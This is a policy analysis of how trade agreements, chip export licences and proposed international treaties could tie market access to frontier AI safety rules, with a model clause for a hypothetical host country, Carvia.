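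The convention is a poor substitute for the frontier duties. It obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies, or companies acting for them, use AI. States must also address risks from other private companies, but they can choose how. The convention requires states to have measures for assessing and managing risks, but it sets no computing threshold and no specific duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect it from theft. Ukraine and Moldova have signed it too, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they will regulate frontier models.

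### How far each part has got

In the table, "planned" means a government has announced the measure, and "drafted" means it has published a legal text. The dates show when the evidence for each country was current.

| Country | Banned uses | High-risk systems | National AI authority | General-purpose and frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (mid-2026) | Planned, as part of the AI law | Planned, with standards due by the end of 2028 | Planned, with a bill due in June 2028 | Covered by one draft of uncertain status; no supervisor planned |
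| Moldova (2026) | Planned | Planned | Planned, but not yet chosen | No separate plan |
| Kosovo (April 2026) | Absent, recommended for the first stage | Absent, recommended for the second stage | Absent, recommended for the first stage | Absent, recommended for the last stage |
| Norway (June 2025) | Drafted | Drafted | Drafted, with Nkom as coordinator | Drafted; supervisor depends on the EEA decision |
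| Switzerland (February 2025) | Absent | Absent, with some sector rules planned | Undecided | Absent |

None of these entries is marked "enacted", so the table records intentions and cannot show which rules the countries will apply. The entries for Ukraine, Moldova and Kosovo also come partly from documents that donors paid for or helped to shape, and parliaments may not vote for the donors' priorities.

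Ukraine, Moldova and Kosovo each have a plan or recommendation for a national AI authority, but none has a clear plan for supervising frontier developers. Norway comes closest, but only because the EEA agreement would require it to adopt the relevant chapter along with the rest of the Act.

Ukraine's bill, due to reach the Cabinet by the end of December 2026, will be better evidence than any of these plans. The most relevant article will be the one that names the office responsible for receiving and checking a frontier developer's safety report.

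## What existing trade agreements say about AI

Ukraine and Moldova are preparing AI laws even though their trade terms with the EU do not depend on it. Other governments have started to include AI in trade agreements. China and Mauritius were the first to mention it, in 2019. A year later, Australia and Singapore gave AI its own article in theirs (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025, *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*).

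### How many agreements mention AI

By January 2025, 16 trade agreements mentioned AI, 14 of them involving economies in Asia and the Pacific, according to IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), by three trade specialists at the UN's commission for the region. In December 2025, Kushe and Mugdha counted 18. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, 2 percent of agreements have explicit AI provisions, while 34 percent have a provision on data crossing borders and 7 percent have one on source code.

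The WTO's figure comes from Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller's *TAPED*, a University of Lucerne dataset that records 130 kinds of provision in trade agreements signed since 2000. The figure is probably a little low, because TAPED codes AI clauses only in agreements signed after 2021, according to the *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025), which would leave out the Chinese and Australian agreements just mentioned. The dataset also excludes non-binding "digital partnerships", which the EU uses to promote its approach to AI. But even the highest count is under 4 percent of the 477 agreements that TAPED listed in September 2025.

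Singapore has done more than any other state to spread AI clauses in trade agreements. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* compares 12 agreements from 2019 to 2023 and finds that a group led by Singapore extended digital trade rules to new subjects, including AI, mostly in non-binding language.

### What the clauses require

Nine of the 14 Asia-Pacific agreements have similar provisions specifically on AI. In them, the parties recognise that AI is important, promote "ethical, trusted and responsible" use through internationally aligned frameworks, and cooperate on matters such as research and commercial opportunities. Six of the nine don't name a framework. The other three, all with the United Kingdom, refer to the OECD's AI principles or the Global Partnership on AI, neither of which is binding.

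A promise to promote responsible AI would be hard to break. A government can hold a conference and claim to have complied, and the common wording doesn't require it to test a model, report an incident or set up a regulator.

TAPED separates binding ("hard") clauses from non-binding ("soft") ones mainly by their verbs. "Shall" and "must" count as hard, while "recognise", "promote" and "should" count as soft. "Shall endeavour" also counts as soft, because "endeavour" cancels the duty that "shall" would create. A promise to cooperate is soft unless the treaty sets out a specific framework and time for it. Ukraine's 1994 promise to the EU was soft by this test, and its 2014 duty of approximation is hard.

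However, a hard clause is not always enforceable. Governments sometimes write "shall" and then exempt the whole chapter from arbitration, so the codebook records separately whether a clause is subject to dispute settlement.

Kushe and Mugdha describe the wording of explicit AI clauses as largely aspirational, though the surveys include no separate count of how many are binding. Binding rules are much more common for data. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined 16 agreements signed by 50 countries and classified ten as having an obligation to let data cross borders.

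One of those ten is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), whose members include China, Japan, Australia and the countries of South-East Asia. It bars governments from blocking the transfer of business data out of the country, except where necessary for a legitimate public policy. A footnote adds that the necessity of such a measure "shall be decided by the implementing Party". A government can therefore restrict data transfers whenever it judges that necessary, and its partners have little ground to object.

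Khorana and Mahate use their findings to score each agreement on an "AI index", with up to 15 points in each of five areas: data privacy, data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. The average score is 30 out of 75. These areas matter to AI companies, but none concerns dangerous capabilities or model security, so an agreement could score 75 without any safety rules. In this literature, "AI-relevant provisions" usually means rules that help AI companies trade.

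### The ECIPE study

The same caution applies to the most detailed estimate of these provisions' effects, *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (preferential trade agreements). In this study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel (2025) asked whether soft clauses increase trade as much as binding ones.

The study sorts 22 types of provision from TAPED into five groups: customs duties on digital goods, data protection, data flows, intellectual property, and newer subjects such as data sharing, interoperability and AI. It found 537 such provisions in 137 agreements, of which 60 percent were binding. All the customs provisions were binding, while those on data flows and newer subjects were more often non-binding.

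The study then looks at trade in sectors where the share of European firms using AI in 2021 was at or above the median for all sectors, from IT services (28 percent) down to wood and paper products (7 percent). It uses a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how a policy affects trade between pairs of countries. In simplified form:

trade between two countries = exp(a × agreement + b × depth + controls)

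Here "agreement" is 1 if the two countries share an agreement with at least one of the selected provisions and 0 otherwise. "Depth" runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of provisions. The controls remove the effects of each country's economic conditions in each year, lasting features of the pair such as distance, and any steady trend in trade between the two countries.

For binding provisions, the estimates are a = −0.026 and b = 0.150. Trade is therefore higher by exp(0.150 − 0.026) − 1, or about 13.2 percent, for agreements at full depth, compared with 11.8 percent for soft provisions at the same depth. At half depth, the binding estimate falls to exp(0.075 − 0.026) − 1, or about 5 percent.

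Both results are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. They lose significance when the model allows for delayed effects and when it tests whether trade rose before the provisions applied. Sisto and van der Marel conclude that their findings hold up under these checks, but that is too generous. Another version, covering all sectors, gives more precise estimates of roughly 13 percent for binding provisions and 8.5 percent for soft ones. But those figures come from multiplying an effect of about 1 percent by 12.17, the average number of such agreements per country, so they don't describe the effect of one agreement.

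A more basic problem is that the study's trade data end in 2020, the year the first stand-alone AI article appeared. The effects it measures therefore come almost entirely from older rules on customs duties, data and intellectual property.

It also measures trade, not safety. Higher software exports between two countries are not evidence that either government checks what the software can do. If the estimates are right, they are slightly discouraging for a safety agreement, because governments that want more trade can get nearly the same gain from soft clauses and so have little commercial reason to accept binding ones.

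### Source code clauses and audits of AI models

Some binding clauses could hinder safety regulators. Source code clauses, for example, prohibit governments from demanding a program's source code (the text that programmers write and a computer runs) as a condition of selling the software in their country. Some governments have made this demand. Companies treat source code as a trade secret, and handing it over exposes them to theft or forced sharing with local rivals.

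AI regulators sometimes need source code too. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when it evaluates the model. A country that copied this power might already have promised its trading partners not to use it. The seriousness of the conflict depends on the exceptions in each trade agreement, which vary a good deal. The table compares clauses from three agreements: the EU's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore, the CPTPP (a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries), and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA).

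| Agreement | What a government may not demand as a condition of sale | Who can still get access |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (signed 2018) | Source code of mass-market software, but not of software for critical infrastructure | Nobody by name; a regulator would have to rely on the pact's general exceptions |
| USMCA (signed 2018) | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
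| EU–Singapore (signed 2025) | Source code of software | Regulators, courts and product certification bodies checking compliance with the law |

Singapore is a party to both the CPTPP and an agreement with the EU. It would find it much easier to defend a demand to see a European company's code than a Japanese company's, because the EU agreement, unlike the CPTPP, specifies which officials may inspect code.

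If Canada required every frontier developer to hand over its training code before releasing a model, an American company could object that this made handing over source code a condition of sale, which the USMCA forbids. Canada would reply that it was carrying out an inspection. The agreement makes an exception for a "specific" inspection, but the text does not settle whether a routine check of every new model qualifies. Canada would have a stronger case if it asked for the code after an incident, but by then the model would be on the market.

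The company's home country also matters, because these clauses protect software owned by people or companies from the other parties. The CPTPP clause has the weakest exception for regulators, but it does little for most frontier developers because the United States and China are not in the CPTPP. The USMCA clause covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Many safety tests don't need source code. To find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, testers mostly need to ask it questions, ideally using a version without its safeguards. Source code matters more for checking how the company trained the model or how well it protects the model from theft.

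The most valuable part of a frontier model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. As Kushe and Mugdha point out, the source code clauses don't mention weights, safety documentation or audits. A regulator could take this to mean that it may demand the weights, since a list of numbers isn't source code in the ordinary sense. But a developer covered by the USMCA could argue that the weights belong to an algorithm, which that agreement also protects. Negotiators could settle the question with one sentence on weights, which the older agreements lack because their drafters had ordinary software in mind.

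The European Parliament wants to go further than any of the three texts. In its May 2026 resolution on AI and trade, it asked that digital trade agreements preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also asked that independent researchers and civil society have access to source code and algorithms. The exceptions in the table cover public authorities and, in the EU's case, certification bodies, so a university team would still need the company's permission or appointment by a regulator to examine a model's code.

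### Conditions in recent American deals

As of December 2026, no known trade agreement makes market access depend on a partner's AI safety rules. The published surveys end in late 2025, so there is less evidence for the past year. But in May 2026 the European Parliament was still asking the Commission to include AI cooperation clauses in future agreements, which it probably would not have done if the EU already had something stronger.

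The United States has used trade terms to change a partner's technology rules, though for a different purpose. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in October 2025, in which it agreed to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from supplying items that those controls restrict. The controls cover the advanced chips used to train AI models, and Malaysia mattered because American officials suspected that traders were sending chips through it to China. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products.

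In some ways this is a stricter bargain than the EU's with Ukraine. Malaysia agreed to follow rules that another government can change on its own, whereas a new EU act binds Ukraine only after both sides add it to the annexes. Malaysia's reward was mostly relief from higher tariffs, which the United States had announced that April and then offered to reduce. This is closer to Nordhaus's tariffs on countries outside a climate club than to the EU's staged opening of its market. The agreement also allows the United States to restore the tariffs if Malaysia signs a trade deal with another country that threatens essential American interests.

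The tariff threat became much weaker in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the tariffs did not authorise them. Partners that had made concessions to avoid tariffs then had reason to question what they were still getting in return.

It is also unclear how much the deal changed Malaysian policy. In July 2025, three months before signing, Malaysia had already begun to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips. The government may have acted to get a better deal, or because it feared losing its own supply of chips. As with Ukraine's telecoms reform, the order of events is not enough to tell these motives apart.

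American chip export licences come closer to making access depend on security. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This is real conditionality, since a company that breaks the terms can lose its supply. But the licences apply to particular buyers and do not require either state to pass a law. Their conditions are meant to keep the chips from unauthorised users and do not require buyers to test the models they train on them.

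An AI safety agreement could use the same method. However, American officials had a specific list of controlled goods, and customs officers can count chips, whereas there is no comparable list of tests that a safe model must pass.

### The European Parliament's resolution

The EU's own plans for AI in trade agreements are gentler. On 20 May 2026, members adopted the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026). Three of its requests to the Commission concern other countries' AI rules:

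- to work towards a "global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks" from advanced AI;
- to form a coalition of like-minded partners that would move faster towards high standards of safety, transparency and fundamental rights;
- to include provisions on regulatory cooperation on AI in all future digital trade chapters and agreements.

The request for a minimum level of protection against the most serious risks is the one most relevant to frontier AI, but the resolution doesn't say which risks those are or what protection each would need. It suggests pursuing this through the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's ethics framework, all of which are voluntary. The British agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore already refer to two of these, and the references have created no duty to test anything.

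Parliament wants the EU to offer coalition partners practical help alongside closer alignment of rules, including joint investment in secure computing and testing facilities and partnerships on skills. A country such as Moldova, which has yet to choose an AI authority and exports little software, could gain more from access to a shared testing centre than from a tariff cut on software. The brokers and regulators Langbein studied in Ukraine benefited from similar help. But the resolution doesn't make the help depend on whether a partner has adopted a given rule.

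The cooperation clauses would be the easiest of the three to achieve and would probably change the least. Parliament describes their purpose as "mutual understanding of regulatory approaches". The clauses have some value, because officials who already know each other can share a warning about a dangerous model more quickly. But a partner could attend every meeting for ten years and never adopt an AI law without breaching them.

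This falls well short of market access conditionality, because the resolution names no AI rules that a partner could adopt in return for more access to the EU market. The "enforceable provisions" it asks for concern unfair competition and technology-related distortions of trade in goods. It also warns that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation, and that diverging AI rules could fragment markets and raise trade costs. A majority worried about those costs may not want to add AI conditions of its own.

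The resolution does not bind the Commission, which negotiates trade agreements on the EU's behalf. But the EU cannot conclude a trade agreement without Parliament's consent, so Parliament could refuse a digital trade deal that lacked an AI clause. Because Parliament has asked only for cooperation, the Commission could satisfy it with wording much like that of the 2020 Australia–Singapore agreement. Kushe and Mugdha would prefer clauses with deadlines for turning best efforts into binding commitments.

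## How frontier AI safety could be written into a trade agreement

Researchers have been designing ways to tie trade to AI safety since at least 2023. Most designed them for a global body or a treaty led by the United States and China, which is far more ambitious than an annex to an association agreement, but several of their ideas could also be used in such an annex.

### Certifying states instead of companies

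*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards and certify the states that meet them. To be certified, a state would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. National regulators would examine the companies in their own country, such as OpenAI in the United States, and the IAIO would examine the regulators.

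This division is partly meant to protect secrets. International inspectors who visited every developer could learn valuable training methods, and the governments of leading AI states would probably refuse to admit them. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. This would suit Moldova or Kosovo, which have nobody to supervise a frontier developer.

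As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that every certified state require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies.

Members would enforce certification by banning the import or sale of AI products whose supply chains involve an uncertified state. For example, if a Brazilian company sold hospitals scheduling software built on a model from an uncertified state, France would have to keep the software out even if Brazil were certified. Members could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified states.

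Under the basic version of the scheme, the IAIO asks its members to adopt these restrictions and each government decides for itself. But every government would rather let others bear the cost of cutting off a trading partner. The strong version therefore certifies a state only if its own law already contains the restrictions, so a government that wanted to exempt a friendly state would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the strong version would be harder to launch. If a few large markets left, others could also leave in turn, which is the same coordination problem that climate clubs face.

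The model comes from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain ships from those that fail. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It assesses both the wording of a country's laws and, using 11 defined outcomes, whether the controls work.

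Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, and that 76 percent of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Neither figure shows that the threat of exclusion caused these improvements. Aircraft became safer for many reasons. Trager and colleagues themselves accept that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Practical help may also have mattered. After ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

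Software is also harder to stop than an aeroplane, which officials can stop when it lands. To enforce the ban on the Brazilian software, French officials would need to know which model it used, and the seller could change the model overnight. The report notes that software is difficult to control and predicts that export rules will adapt, but it doesn't explain how an importing state would trace the supply chain.

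### A conditional treaty and control of chips

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and find suggested training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. They then recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" for models above a threshold, whether civilian or military:

- National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it.
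- Public evaluators with access to a model's inner workings would test it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the work.
- Accredited auditors, who could be private firms, would check the developer's security and risk management.
- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used.
- States would verify all this with customs and financial records, remote monitoring and inspections.

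Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in the benefits of AI the two most promising incentives for joining the treaty, but its provisions include no trade reward or penalty. They also say the treaty would need both the United States and China in order to be effective.

The UK's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a trade agreement cannot yet rely on a pass mark to decide market access. It can reasonably require that competent people test a model and that a regulator acts on what they find.

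Other proposals use chips as the reward. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states that followed an international agency's safeguards could buy the most advanced chips in large numbers. New chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so buyers have to keep buying them. A chip supplier would therefore still have something to withhold several years later, unlike the EU after its early tariff cuts for Ukraine. Belfield expects complaints of unfairness, particularly from big chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and more attempts at smuggling.

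The stricter draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Chip sales between members would be allowed by default, and sales to anyone else would be blocked by default. The EU is very unlikely to adopt the ban, which would stop most frontier development, but it could borrow the draft's administrative rules. These would require states to register their larger groups of chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

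Renting chips is an obvious way around controls on their sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals in detail. Seven include on-site inspectors and three include export controls on AI chips, but only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. A trade agreement is well suited to filling this gap because renting out computing power is a traded service.

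### A model clause

Suppose a country called Carvia has an association agreement with the EU and cheap hydropower. None of its companies trains frontier models, but an American cloud company runs a 100-megawatt data centre there with about 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, the chips could reach the AI Act's training-compute threshold in about 28 hours.

The EU and Carvia could add an article on frontier AI to the trade part of their agreement, with an annex listing Carvia's duties:

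1. Carvia registers every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips and updates the register every 90 days.
2. Data centre operators identify their customers. They notify the regulator before any customer starts a training run likely to pass 10^25 operations, counting all the sites that the customer uses.
3. Anyone who trains such a model in Carvia, or runs it there, meets the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, even if the model is never released. The risk assessment covers Carvia and the EU, and serious incidents are reported to both.
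4. An independent regulator can inspect sites, fine companies and order an operator to stop a run.

The 1,000-chip figure comes from Trager and colleagues. A data centre of that size would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the threshold, so a clause aimed at the largest models has little need to cover smaller data centres. Scher and colleagues would register any group of more than 16 chips, but 16 chips would need almost 20 years to reach it. The annex should also specify how the threshold can change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that proposals have paid little attention to how their limits would be relaxed, and considers a limit that rises once a stated condition is met.

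**What inspectors could check.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and control methods by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are usable now. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, and did so with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. However, nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

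The clause should therefore rely on records, meters and visits, and let the parties add chip-based checks to the annex later. Such checks may start with exports, because buyers in countries that worry the United States would like a way to prove they are complying with their licences, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

Ukraine's agreement permits inspections but doesn't require any. Carvia's should set a minimum, such as two visits a year to each large site, one of them at short notice. The EU and Carvia would agree on a list of inspectors in advance, and neither Carvia nor the operator could choose which of them came. Inspectors would have the right to see billing records, power logs and incident files, and to question staff. Carvia could still withhold a document on security grounds, but the EU could then refuse to open the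 next stage.

The EU has few barriers left to lift, because a Carvian software company can already sell there if its products meet the AI Act. As a reward, the EU would have to offer access to areas that are still closed.

| Stage | Deadline | What inspectors must find | What the EU opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | A complete register, and operators who know their customers | Shared testing facilities and training for Carvian officials |
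| 2 | 24 months | The law and its by-laws in force, and a staffed regulator that has visited every registered site | Acceptance of Carvian safety certificates for high-risk AI products |
| 3 | 36 months | A further year of inspections, with every serious fault corrected or the run stopped | The right to bid for public cloud contracts in the EU |

The most valuable reward comes last, for enforcement, because enforcing a law is harder than passing one. The EU would have 90 days to decide on each stage and would have to give written reasons for a refusal. Carvia could take a missed deadline to arbitration, which Ukraine cannot do under Article 475.

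If Carvia let its enforcement lapse, the EU could return to the old terms for the latest stage. The notice period and the right to a quick review would be the same as in Ukraine's 2025 farm trade terms. Incident reports would continue during a suspension, whereas the Swiss regulator lost its access to the EU's device database.

**Whether Carvia would accept.** Suppose the access is worth €50 million a year to Carvia. Carvia sees a 75 percent chance that the EU will deliver the access if Carvia complies, and expects nothing if it doesn't. The expected reward for complying is then €37.5 million a year, so Carvia should agree if the regulator costs €10 million.

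But the American company is also considering a second data centre, worth €40 million a year to Carvia in wages and taxes, and says it will build in a neighbouring country if the clause goes through. If Carvia believes this, its cost rises to €50 million and it refuses the clause. If the neighbour signs the same clause, building there would no longer avoid it, and Carvia's cost drops back to €10 million. Belfield calls a country that attracts developers with lax rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The EU would do better to negotiate with several host countries together and set a minimum number of signatories, as Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests.

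### What the clause would add to the AI Act

If the company in Carvia sells its model in the EU, the AI Act already applies. The clause would add local inspections and give Carvia's government its own incident reports, but the company would do much the same safety work without it. The clause makes more difference if the company doesn't sell its model in the EU.

| Activity in Carvia | Does the AI Act apply? | What the clause adds |
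|---|---|---|
| Training a model for sale in the EU | Yes | Local inspection and incident reports for Carvia |
| Training a model for sale only outside the EU | Generally not | All four frontier duties |
| Running a model used only inside the company, with staff in the EU using its output | Disputed | A clear answer, and all four duties |
| The same, with nobody in the EU using its output | Probably not | All four frontier duties |
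| Renting out chips to a developer | Not as such | Registration, customer checks and stop orders |

The last row follows from Article 2 of the Act, which, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers those who develop, use, import or distribute AI, or build it into products. The list does not include a company that only owns the building and the chips.

The best argument for a clause on frontier AI safety is the models that never leave the company. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. They can use such a model to design its successors. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers internal use and calls this an open question.

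The AI Act's wording seems to exclude models that only the developer's own engineers use. The Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

However, the Commission's guidelines list use in a company's internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Companies normally build an internal model into a larger system with tools and permissions, and putting that system into service may bring the model under the Act. Purely internal processes have an exemption, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo concludes that the Act is best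 read as covering internal use, except for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

That reading is persuasive when a developer has engineers in Dublin who use the model's results. It doesn't help much when the model runs in Carvia and all its users are in California, because each argument depends on some link to the EU.

The gap is limited because once a company releases a model in the EU, its duties cover the model's whole life, including development. The clause therefore matters most for models that a company never releases in the EU, and for harm that occurs before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had run that test in Carvia, the clause would have required a report to Carvia's regulator, whether or not the company planned to sell those models.

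Models sold only outside the EU are probably a smaller concern for now, because a company that has spent billions on a frontier model has good reason to want European customers, although it may delay the European release. A developer could also avoid the clause by moving its internal work from Carvia to Texas, and no agreement with Carvia can prevent that.

### Leverage over the states that produce AI

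The EU's trade leverage is greatest over countries with very little frontier AI to regulate. For example, the EU accounts for over half of Ukraine's trade, but Ukraine trains no frontier models. The strongest models come from American companies, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including the EU.

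The United States has also used trade threats to fight EU digital rules. A White House memorandum of February 2025 said the administration would consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that it saw as unfair to American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries that had digital taxes or regulations, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The main targets were digital taxes and rules for online platforms, so Washington might object less to safety checks on a data centre. But the threat to restrict chips would be very effective against Carvia. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling did not affect export licensing, and if American officials told Carvia that its next shipment of chips depended on rejecting the clause, the EU could offer little to match it.

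The United States could also make the clause work through its export licences for chips. Its licences for buyers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia already impose security and reporting conditions, and it could add safety testing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a multilateral version, in which governments agree on common rules and national export agencies apply them when they issue licences.

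The main reply to the leverage problem is that countries which host computing capacity matter even if they develop no models. Gomes reports that 30 countries have public cloud regions with the graphics processors used for AI. A region is a cluster of data centres from which companies rent out computing power. The United States and China together have 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world has 52. Counting regions makes the other host countries look more important than they are, because a region in a small country may have far fewer chips than one in Virginia.

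However, a small share of the world's chips can be enough to train a model that reaches the AI Act's compute threshold. The American licences allow each Gulf buyer up to 35,000 chips, which is under 0.2 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total. Even at the speed of an H100, 35,000 chips could reach the threshold in a little over three days. Agreements with host countries could therefore stop a developer from escaping supervision by moving abroad, but they would not give the EU a say over what OpenAI or DeepSeek does at home.

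Hosts would also have to find the chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Public sources link most of the world's frontier chips to an owner, but one careful search, limited to large sites, found the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. Carvia's 100-megawatt site would be hard to hide, but to find a site with 1,000 chips, the regulator would depend on sales records, electricity bills and whistleblowers.

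Open-weight models would escape most of the clause. Once a Chinese company has published a model, people in Carvia can run it on their own machines, and no inspector can recall it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. The clause would cover a large operator that hosted or retrained such a model, but not a small group using it privately. Gomes argues that tight restrictions can push users towards services that nobody supervises.

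The EU's one source of real power over chip supply is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands could demand safety rules in return for export licences. But withholding the machines would also cut the supply of chips to Europe and start a dispute with the United States, so few governments would believe the threat.

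Trade leverage could weaken further as AI improves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers it uncertain whether states with advanced AI will continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, and notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if they do. A country whose AI systems could supply most of what it now imports would have little to fear from losing a foreign market.

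### Limits in world trade law

The EU and most of its partners belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit how far members can favour one country over another. Trager and colleagues argue that the import and export controls they propose are, at first sight, compatible with those rules. They assume that the rules apply to AI, but acknowledge that this is debatable because no WTO agreement deals with AI specifically.

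Under the basic rule of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give it to like goods from every other member. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies a similar rule to services, and companies sell most AI as services.

Free trade agreements are an exception to the WTO's equal-treatment rules. Article XXIV of GATT allows members to favour each other if they remove barriers on substantially all their trade and do not raise barriers against outsiders, and Article V of GATS has a similar rule for services. This exception would protect much of what the EU might offer Carvia. The equal-treatment rules also largely exclude public procurement, so opening cloud contracts to Carvian bidders should cause little difficulty. If the EU accepts Carvia's certificates for AI services, GATS requires it to give other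 countries a fair chance to earn the same recognition.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose is much harder to defend, because it raises barriers against outsiders and the free-trade exception does not cover it. It closely resembles an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of that ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it, because it required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. In 2001, the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that recognised other programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI certificate would therefore have to allow for different laws that achieve the same result, and might need an exception for safe products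 from uncertified states.

For AI in physical goods, such as robots, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also applies. It permits product rules that protect safety or national security, but these should follow international standards where suitable ones exist. This is a reason to have a body like the IAIO write the standards, because a ban based only on the EU's own view of what counts as safe would be easier to challenge.

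If a measure breaks the equal-treatment rules, a government can defend it as necessary to protect life or health. Judges then weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of the aim and think that controls based on agreed standards would probably pass the test if they worked.

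The last point is a bigger problem than they acknowledge. If the worry is that imported software is dangerous, the EU can test it, as the AI Act already provides, and doesn't need to ban everything from the country. The ban is easier to justify where the danger comes from a model that its developer never exports, because testing imports would not detect that danger. But the government must then show that blocking unrelated AI products would make that developer safer, which is difficult.

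Governments could also invoke GATT's national security exception. It lets a state take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in matters such as nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. Controls on chips that might supply a foreign army fit the exception fairly well, but a ban on hospital scheduling software imposed because its underlying model came from an uncertified state would be much harder to justify.

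## What partial adoption of frontier AI rules would leave uncovered

Carvia, the hypothetical host country, could sign the model clause on frontier AI and still enact only part of it. Ukraine passed laws without the by-laws they needed, and it copied definitions of state aid without the power to stop a payment. Similar omissions in frontier AI rules would leave gaps, some of them far more dangerous than a gap in dairy rules.

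### Three laws with the same aim

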